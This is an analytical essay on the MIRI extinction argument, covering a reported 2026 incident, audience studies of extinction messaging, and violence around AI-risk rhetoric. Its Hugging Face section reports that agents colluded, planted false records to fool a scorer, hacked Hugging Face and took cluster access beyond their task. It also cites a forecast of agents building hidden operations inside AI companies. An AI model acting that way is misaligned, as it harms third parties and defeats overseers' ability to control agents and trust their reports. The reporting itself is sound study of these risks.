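The scenario's theory of how AI acquires goals can be tested sooner. Early language models learned to imitate human text and carried out few tasks by themselves. The scenario predicted that companies would add training in long tasks such as programming and hacking, which would teach AI to want success and whatever had helped it succeed before. The AI would then sometimes pursue success in ways its makers had not intended.

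Yudkowsky and Soares gave no dates for their story about Sable, but one detail has since come true. Kraus notes that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis as soon as its training ends. People used AI to prove it in November 2026, and no takeover has followed. This counts only slightly against the story, because Sable also has to want to escape and be able to plan for it, and skill at mathematics guarantees neither.

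### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most important recent evidence comes from a July 2026 test of how well OpenAI's agents could exploit software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events for METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined records of about 1,300 agent runs, including the agents' private reasoning.

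OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce correct answers, but believed an automatic scorer would also check their methods.

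The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked, though early accounts, including Alexander's, assumed they were after the answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI never put the check they feared in place, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. At least 7% of the records contained false entries that agents had planted. The false entries the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people.

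Most of the agents stopped suddenly on 12 July for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, agents in a separate test then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters, which finally set off the company's alarm on 19 July.

The investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 5% of the agents involved ran on that same model, and the rest ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and the agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

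Even so, the incident is good evidence for the second step of the extinction argument, that capable AI will pursue goals and get around obstacles. The agents persisted for days, divided the work and kept trying new approaches. Alexander calls it a "textbook-perfect" case of what "AI 2027" predicted about goals, though he is judging his own forecast.

The incident also supports part of the third step, that training does not reliably give AI the aims its makers intend. The agents were told to use only one specified flaw in each program. They understood the rule and put great effort into getting round it. But they were trying to pass the test OpenAI had set, which is very different from pursuing an alien purpose of their own. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of the teamwork.

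Barnett and colleagues could accept much of this. They had named reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score by cheating, as one of the most plausible future risks. The agents' behaviour also often looked human, especially when they pressed one another to make sacrifices for the group. The incident is harder to reconcile with their confidence that companies make each generation more controllable by finding and fixing faults. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) recalls that six months earlier a typical publicly known case involved a single agent tampering with its own test.

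The incident gives little support to the fourth step, that almost any aim conflicts with human survival. The agents did take access and equipment that belonged to others because it was useful, as the theory predicts. But their goal was a passing score, and Wijk and colleagues describe no attempt to injure anyone. The incident also doesn't show that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, since these agents were far from superintelligent and lost.

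The sixth step is that there will be no second try, and the evidence for it is mixed. People survived this failure and could study it, as believers in gradual improvement would expect. MIRI expects a sufficiently clever AI to behave well until it can win, but these agents broke the rules long before they could. However, OpenAI took more than a week to notice. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have stayed hidden if they had been trying to fool people rather than a scorer.

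The incident should therefore make a reader somewhat more worried, but not nearly certain of doom. If it was twice as likely under the doom theory as under its rival, someone who had put the risk at 5% should now put it at about 9.5%. To reach MIRI's 90%, that person would need evidence 171 times as likely under the doom theory as under its rival.

Some sceptics dismissed the attack, saying that the agents had only done what someone programmed them to do or had merely reflected their training data. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* replies that OpenAI was responsible for its models but did not fully control them, having left them almost unattended for days. Training data might explain the agents' behaviour, but they still broke into Hugging Face.

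The attack also tests some details of the story about Sable. Kraus complained that the story needs its characters to be implausibly careless, since Sable's makers do no real safety testing and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Hugging Face did better than those agencies. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that on 16 July the company announced that it had contained an intrusion run entirely by an autonomous agent. Hugging Face had relied heavily on its own AI to detect the attack. OpenAI's conduct was closer to that of the careless characters in the book.

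Kraus also thought that visible trouble might lead governments to act, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". After the attack, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to turn their systems off quickly. Alexander thought it was too soon to credit the attack for the proposal. Proposing a bill is also much easier than passing one, so the disagreement remains open.

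Cotra draws the most alarming conclusion of anyone who investigated the attack. She writes that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that agents could set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company, recruit newer models to it, and slowly gain control of the company's research. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same systems.

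One commenter listed possible ways to seize power, such as nanotechnology, robots and biological weapons, and thought that most of them would still be out of reach in six months. Another replied that Cotra's six-month forecast covered only the first stage. Her "50% of the way" estimate is one expert's impression and has no agreed unit of measurement. She made a narrower, more useful forecast in late August 2026, that leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation within six months. That forecast falls due at the end of February 2027, and controlled tests could check whether agents have the ability. Outsiders would find it much harder to confirm a real operation that worked as she describes.

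## What extinction messages do to an audience

MIRI's staff speak bluntly partly because they think bluntness works. Some of their critics expect talk of extinction to alienate people, and others expect it to make people forget the harm AI already does. Academics, campaigners and market researchers have tested these predictions on more than 14,000 people. In most of the tests, a warning made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, but it is much less clear that warnings make anyone act.

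### Belief in the danger

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risk, ran one of the first tests of these messages. In its study, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, 500 American and Dutch people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, then read an article or watched a video about the danger and estimated again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

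The survey had no comparison group. Everyone answered the same question before and after reading a warning, so participants could easily guess how the researchers hoped their answers would change. A small pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, has this problem to a greater degree. After an average of three minutes with educational material, 79% of participants said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks. People who have just read something a researcher gave them may say out of politeness that it affected them.

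AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggests that such answers are noisy. In its main poll, 500 Americans gave a p(doom), read one of eleven short arguments and then gave a p(doom) again. The second time, 20% gave a higher figure, 15% gave a lower one and 65% did not change their answer. The average rose by only about 1.3%. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. The pollsters introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It was third worst at raising people's estimates, yet participants rated it the third most compelling.

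In an earlier round, the pollsters listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. The argument from expert opinion did worst in the main poll. Participants read that experts put the chance of extinction at perhaps 5%, which was below the participants' own median of 11%. One reader of the results guessed that people had moved towards the experts' number. AI Impacts calls the exercise "small and scrappy", and nobody checked the analysis carefully for errors. Still, the results are a reason not to read much into a shift of a few points.

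At a Harvard book event in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both surveys. Of these, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

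Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. Ten people are too few to show that experts are harder to persuade, but it would make sense if people who already knew the objections changed their estimates less.

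The event had no control group either, and one of the paper's two authors was the speaker, who had a book to promote. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the matched results. Attendees answered in broad ranges, so a move from "40–60%" to "60–80%" counted as a rise of 20 points. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, and also that people may have felt social pressure to agree with the talk they had just heard.

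Researchers with no apparent interest in spreading the warning have found a narrower effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views. To check that reading could change views at all, they also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risk. These readers came away more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. But the result was inconclusive on whether people might lose control of AI, the topic closest to Yudkowsky's argument.

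### Concern for present harms

Critics who call the extinction story a distraction predict that people who hear it will worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance and had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent. One group read five headlines about existential risk, another five about present harms and a third five about AI's benefits. A control group read none.

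People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They were not consistently less concerned about present harms. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They corrected because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and even if all were false, three or four would pass an uncorrected 5% test by chance. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

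The paper's title is therefore slightly too strong. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense" of attention to present ones. The experiments also measured concern on separate scales, so a participant could give every risk a high score, whereas someone deciding which campaign to support has to choose.

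### Credibility and the messenger

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, found in a dissertation experiment with 1,200 Americans that a warning can frighten people and still seem exaggerated to them. Three groups each read a different article about catastrophic risk from AI. One article described only the dangers, one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. A fourth group served as a control.

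The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of the people who read it, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. But readers found that article less credible, which partly offset the effect of the fear.

The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other two did. All three raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no statistically significant differences between them. The hopeful article raised it slightly more, apparently because its readers found it more believable and were more confident that regulation would work.

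These results give some support to MIRI's choice of undiluted warnings, since fear increased support for the more drastic measure. However, a six-month pause is much less drastic than a worldwide ban. Johanna used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Johanna also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

Credibility also depends on who gives the warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. In July, participants heard that they should fear catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account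 of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The danger had sounded like scaremongering in July, but now it seemed plausible, including to conservatives.

Engagious wanted to find a script that would win support for safety rules. It does not name a client or say how many people took part. It also changed more than one thing between the rounds, so the break-in may not be the only reason the August script did better. That script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it dropped a weak argument that AI makes people stupid.

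Even so, appeals to authority have done badly in two very different tests. The expert-opinion argument was also the weakest in AI Impacts' poll. Distrust of the industry may explain the reaction to the executives. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yudkowsky doesn't run an AI company, so audiences might trust him more, but none of these studies tested him as a messenger.

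Politics may also affect who listens. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. The poll can't show whether the warnings caused the gap.

### Worry without action

Many people who believe AI could kill everyone do not treat it as an urgent problem. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. An earlier survey, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, gives one reason. It examined objections to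 the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, which 59% of Americans had endorsed. Among those who disagreed, the most common objection was that other problems mattered more. Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested which warnings would make people act. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, choosing from four messages each time the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was last or second to last in most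 demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

A forced ranking can show only which messages did better than others. One theme would have come first and another last whether all 18 messages had moved people to act or none had. Three messages are also very few for judging a theme. A single line about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for mental health, and one badly worded line could have done the same to existential risk. Participants were also only predicting what they would do.

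Trippenbach and colleagues work for two organisations that want stronger AI policy and for a campaign agency. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they weren't trying to discredit it. But an earlier survey by one of the organisations, the Seismic Foundation, had pointed to jobs and relationships as better themes, and the paper presents the new test as validation of the argument made in its first half.

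They explain the result by saying that people become defensive when reminded of death, underestimate exponential growth, and ignore dangers with no connection to their own lives. They suggest that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may provoke this defensiveness. They acknowledge that they had no experiment on AI to support this explanation. It also has to account for *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they say changed public opinion. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. This agrees with what Engagious found, since the Hugging Face story also gave people a real event to connect with the larger danger.

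Before the summer of 2026, Trippenbach and colleagues also wrote that three years of warnings about extinction had failed to mobilise the public. Quinnipiac's poll, published on 30 September, found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) had reported a similar result from another poll. The Argument's poll in June asked whether extinction was likely, so the later figures don't show that belief nearly tripled. Someone who puts the risk at 5% can be very concerned about it and still think it unlikely. Measuring change over time requires repeating the same question. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) did this, and found that the share who saw a risk of extinction within 20 years had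 risen from 20% in 2023 to 25%.

Worry about extinction has not led most Americans to support Yudkowsky's policy. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. In the same poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Engagious reports that its July participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. A campaigner who wants safety tests and incident reports may therefore not need to mention extinction.

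### Why the studies seem to disagree

| Study | People | Test | Main result | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 | Estimates before and after a news item | Mean rose from 13.5% to 20.3% | Campaign group |
| AI Impacts | 500 in main poll | Estimates before and after one argument | Mean rose by about 1.3% | Research group that studies AI risk |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 89 | Estimates before and after a book event | Mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9% | Harvard teacher and the speaker |
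| Hou and colleagues | 97 | Views before and after alarming articles | Darker view of AI's effect on society; unclear on loss of control | University researchers |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | Ratings after different headlines | More belief in catastrophe; no consistent loss of concern for present harms | University researchers |
| Johanna | 1,200 | Views after a fearful, hopeful or mixed article | Fear raised perceived risk most but was less credible | Master's student |
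| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | Choice of messages most likely to prompt action | Existential risk came last of six themes | Policy campaigners and a campaign agency |
| Engagious | Not stated | Reactions to two scripts | Executives' warnings failed with conservatives; a real incident worked | Research firm |

Most of these results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A woman who reads a frightening article might raise her estimate of the chance of extinction from 5% to 10%, think the writer is exaggerating, support safety standards she would have supported anyway, and still care more about her job. She would count as a success in the Existential Risk Observatory's survey. In Johanna's experiment she would count towards both higher perceived risk and lower credibility, and in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues she would help to put extinction last.

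The studies also use different comparisons. Johanna compared a frightening article with no article, and nearly any warning can have more effect than none. Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction with losing a job or a child coming to harm, which is a much harder test.

The two largest rises in estimated risk, each between six and seven points, come from studies that had no control group and were run at least partly by people who wanted the public to worry more. That doesn't mean anyone distorted the results, and an hour of discussion ought to change more minds than a short paragraph. But AI Impacts, which also takes the danger seriously, reported a much smaller figure, and its music argument shows why a control is necessary. A cautious reader should conclude that warnings raise belief in the risk a little, mostly among people new to the subject.

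### Advice on what to do

Health researchers have long studied fear appeals, messages that try to persuade by describing a threat. In a 2000 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, Kim Witte and Mike Allen found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when they came with convincing advice on how to avoid the danger. Without that advice, people were more likely to become defensive. A larger meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues in 2015 also found that advice helped, but it found that fear appeals generally worked and identified no conditions under which they backfired. That is a reason to doubt that frightening people about AI will usually drive them away.

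The comparison with health warnings is limited, because a smoker can quit and a traveller can get vaccinated, but nobody can avoid a superintelligence by changing their own habits. Advice about AI has to be political, and people have to believe that it could work. Johanna's results fit this, since people's confidence in regulation helped to explain their support for it. MacAskill's fear that demanding a treaty will make people give up is therefore reasonable, though nobody has tested it on Yudkowsky's readers.

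MIRI's newest advertising raises the same problem. In November 2026, MIRI launched a campaign against superintelligence, with a video meant for cinemas and outdoor advertising planned for New York. The LessWrong user rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, complained that the video says superintelligence threatens everything people love but never explains why, and that even the campaign's website doesn't define the word. rcc thought the video's emotion convinces viewers only that human extinction would be bad, which they already believed. Another user thought the advertisement was fine because many people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI could kill everyone. The September polls suggest that this user is right about what audiences know. But a viewer who already fears AI still needs a reason to think that saying no to it would achieve anything.

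### Yudkowsky's own wording

None of these studies compared Yudkowsky's wording with a hedged version of the same argument. Hoes and Gilardi deliberately kept the tone of their headlines uniform. Johanna varied both tone and content, because the hopeful article described solutions that the frightening one left out. Hou and colleagues kept the content the same and varied whether the text described AI in human terms, which made little difference among 718 readers. They suggest that substance may matter more than style. That may not hold for alarm, because describing software as if it thinks is very different from telling readers that they will all die. If it did hold, much of the dispute about Yudkowsky's tone would be irrelevant.

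A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could write two versions of the six-step argument, equal in length and under the same author's name. One would say that everyone will die. The other would say that everyone could die, give a probability and list the conditions. Readers would get one version at random and then report how likely they thought extinction was, how far they trusted the author and whether they supported a treaty. The researchers could also invite them to write to a legislator and count how many did. (Hoes and Gilardi included a petition in their first experiment, but their article concentrates on the ratings.)

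The test would need many readers, because the difference is probably small. Suppose that answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 and that the two versions truly differ by 0.2 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group would need about

16 × 1.5² / 0.2² = 900 people.

That makes 1,800 readers in all, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for any of their three experiments.

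Researchers would also have to survey the same readers again later, because all the experiments described here measured opinions soon after people read or heard the message. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but it did not follow up its own participants. People who hear the warning repeatedly over several years might become more convinced or might stop listening.

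These studies sampled online volunteers, focus groups and people who go to book talks, but not the legislators and national security officials MIRI most wants to persuade. No one has measured whether Yudkowsky's manner makes officials and scientists less willing to listen to other people who worry about AI. Open Philanthropy suspected in 2016 that MIRI's style had this effect.

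## Whether the rhetoric encourages violence

The dispute over whether extinction warnings lead anyone to violence is about a handful of real cases, because nearly everyone who hears the warnings stays peaceful and an experiment with a few thousand readers can't settle the question. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, who was carrying a document about "our impending extinction". Within two days, a White House adviser blamed "doomers".

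### The attack on Altman's home

In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that Moreno-Gama's firebomb set fire to the top of a driveway gate. Moreno-Gama then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. The attack injured nobody.

Villalobos says Moreno-Gama appears to have written the document himself. In the first part, Moreno-Gama said he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that since he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example". He also listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second part discussed the danger of AI, and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

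Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that includes firebombs under federal law. The first charge carries five to 20 years in prison and the second up to 10, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. The office said it would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

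He also faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, and pleaded not guilty to them on 5 May. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that a judge denied him bail later in May, finding clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a woman who might have helped him. On 8 July a judge set his preliminary hearing in the state case for 19 August. No court had tried any of the charges by then.

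The lawyers disagree about the defendant's state of mind. His public defender says he has a history of autism and mental illness and seemed to be in an acute crisis, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said in April that there was no evidence of mental illness and that he had understood "what he believed his mission to be". ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the court heard at the July hearing that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, or treatment in place of ordinary prosecution. His lawyers, who say he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, were not seeking diversion at that point.

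### His writing and his links to campaigners

The fullest account of Moreno-Gama's earlier writing comes from Garry Tan, a hostile critic of the AI safety movement. Tan runs Y Combinator, a start-up investor that Altman used to head. *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, on Tan's website Garry's List, quotes a January 2026 blog post in which Moreno-Gama called extinction "nearly certain" and wrote, "We must deal with the threat first and ask questions later." Tan says the post included a poem that imagined the deaths of AI developers' children, and that Moreno-Gama had recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to others on a campaign group's server. When reporters asked about a blog under Moreno-Gama's name three days after the attack, the FBI said it still had work to do on that material.

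The campaign group was PauseAI, which wants to halt the most advanced AI development. He joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI says none of his messages explicitly called for violence, although someone had flagged one as "ambiguous".

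Tan calls him a PauseAI member who held six "community roles". PauseAI says he was never a member and had no role in the group. Both may be describing the same facts, because a "role" on Discord can be just a label on a user's account. Tan also says that PauseAI's moderators deleted a post in which another user had complained about violent talk. If that is true, the moderators handled a warning badly, whether or not the argument about extinction is sound.

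Moreno-Gama had also joined the online forum of a smaller group, Stop AI. The group says he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. It told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting several months before the attack.

### The threat of November 2025

Five months before the firebombing, callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to go to OpenAI's San Francisco offices and "murder people". OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place.

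He and the other founder had belonged to PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, says she threw them out because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. Goldman reports that the man later disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of Stop AI's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence.

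Less is known about this case than about the firebombing. The callers reported a threat, but nobody attacked OpenAI's offices that day. The man had been a committed organiser, so if the reports are accurate, his history was quite unlike that of someone who posted 34 messages on a public server.

### Who blames the warnings

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, as writing that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". It also reports that Jenkins asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Altman's response was milder. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that he called fear of AI "justified" but asked people to "de-escalate the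 rhetoric and tactics". He also posted a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping that it might deter the next attacker.

Tan makes the strongest accusation, calling the attack "the predictable endpoint" of an ideology that wealthy donors funded and newspapers spread. He argues that people who spent more than a billion dollars on warnings of extinction persuaded a young man that killing Altman was self-defence.

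Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, makes a more careful version of the argument. She says that when prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" can become radicalised without anyone telling them to attack. She doesn't accuse Yudkowsky or Elmore of calling for violence.

This is plausible, but it applies to more people than she names. AI executives have also said that their technology could cause disaster, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. A frightened reader could find the warning more convincing from him than from a critic of the industry.

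Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, separates groups that want to destroy technology by force from those that campaign for regulation or a pause. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups. He also warns against ignoring these groups, noting that the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machines. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, says that peaceful organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

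Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI, accepts part of both arguments. He thinks it is inappropriate to blame the AI safety community for the attack, but he also says that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme action, so the community has to keep working to prevent radicalisation. His position is the most useful of these because campaigners can act on it without settling who was to blame.

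### The passage about airstrikes

Critics who accuse Yudkowsky in particular of encouraging violence usually cite his 2023 TIME article. In it, he proposed a moratorium on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would enforce it by airstrike if necessary, even against a country that had not signed. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training runs.

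Tan's summary that Yudkowsky "called for airstrikes on data centers" leaves out the treaty and the governments that would enforce it. Under a treaty, a state would know the rule and could comply before anyone used force, and the officials who ordered a strike would have to answer for it. A person can support that kind of enforcement without supporting private violence, just as a person can want police to carry guns without wanting neighbours to shoot suspected burglars. No such treaty existed in April 2026, so Altman was not breaking one.

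Still, the critics have a point, because Yudkowsky does tell readers in the passage that stopping a training run can be worth killing people, including technicians in the building. A reader who accepts this and also believes that governments will never act might decide that someone else must act. Yudkowsky also encouraged the belief that governments won't act, in his "death with dignity" post.

No public evidence shows that Moreno-Gama reasoned this way. Villalobos mentions neither Yudkowsky nor the TIME article, though she included only what she needed to justify an arrest. If investigators found that he had cited the passage as permission, the critics' case would be much stronger. Scott Alexander's complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives such strikes too much prominence also applies to the article.

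### Whether extreme stakes justify extreme acts

Tan compares the attack to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. He says Moreno-Gama had described himself in a college essay as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, and "pulled the lever" because he believed AI would kill everyone.

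Even a strict consequentialist has to know whether a murder would raise or lower the risk of extinction, because high stakes multiply the harm of a mistake as much as the benefit of a success. With eight billion lives at stake, a murder that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, but one that raised it by the same amount would cause as many deaths on average, in addition to the victim's.

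Violence would probably make things worse by Yudkowsky's own standards. If Altman had died, OpenAI would still have had its staff, chips and competitors. Yudkowsky wants a treaty between governments, and politicians are less likely to listen to a movement they associate with firebombs. Elmore was on her way to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration and meet members of Congress when the attack happened. She then had to spend time answering questions about a man she says had little to do with PauseAI.

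Yudkowsky has made a similar argument. Tan says a journalist asked him why he was not attacking data centres if AI was so dangerous. Yudkowsky asked whether the journalist, on reading a headline that he had done so, would think AI had been stopped. If not, he said, "you already know it wouldn't be effective."

Tan objects that this restraint is "strategic, not moral". That is a fair criticism of the answer, since a person who avoids violence only because it would fail might try it after deciding that it could work, and desperate people judge that poorly. But it is not a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's views as a whole. In 2008, he argued in the Sequences that people should keep rules such as the one against killing even when breaking them seems to serve the greater good, because people are too good at inventing such exceptions. Someone who followed that advice would not pull Tan's lever. Yudkowsky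 would do better to give both reasons whenever anyone asks.

Tan also claims that people in the movement privately think the attacker's greatest fault was bad timing. He quotes nobody saying this, and several groups condemned the attack outright. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation "of any kind" have no place in the debate.

A more general problem with the accusation is that it would count against any true warning of mass death. An accurate forecast of a pandemic or a nuclear war could also drive an unstable person to attack whoever seemed responsible. If that were reason enough to keep quiet, nobody could warn the public about the worst dangers. The possibility of violence also isn't evidence that the forecast is false.

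The risk of encouraging violence is a good reason to choose words carefully. Tan quotes a spokesperson for the Center for AI Safety as saying on camera that people should walk to AI laboratories and "burn them down". If the quotation is accurate and the speaker meant it, that is a call for arson, and no estimate of the risk from AI would excuse it. He also quotes Stop AI describing its protests as a way to slow OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone". Most people accept using force to stop a murder, so this wording is more dangerous than a prediction that everyone will die. It is also less accurate, because murder requires intent, and even Yudkowsky is warning of a disaster that AI companies do not intend. Campaigners could drop such language without weakening their warning.

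### What so few cases can show

Tan's third case is from Indianapolis. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor who had backed a new data centre. Gibson's eight-year-old son was inside. Gibson said there was a note reading "No data centers", but police had not shared details of a suspect or a motive.

This case fits Tan's argument badly. Nothing in the note concerned extinction, and many people oppose data centres because of noise and electricity bills. Researchers at Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Robert Pape, who studies political violence at the University of Chicago, has found that Americans increasingly tolerate violence in support of their beliefs. Some attacks connected with AI would therefore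 probably happen even if nobody had predicted that AI would cause human extinction.

In the Altman case, the document is good evidence that fear of extinction influenced the choice of target, if Moreno-Gama wrote it and carried out the attack. It is weaker evidence that the fear made him violent. A psychotic person may build delusions out of whatever frightening ideas are available, and might otherwise have attacked someone else or nobody. Someone already drawn to violence may also look for a cause that seems to excuse it.

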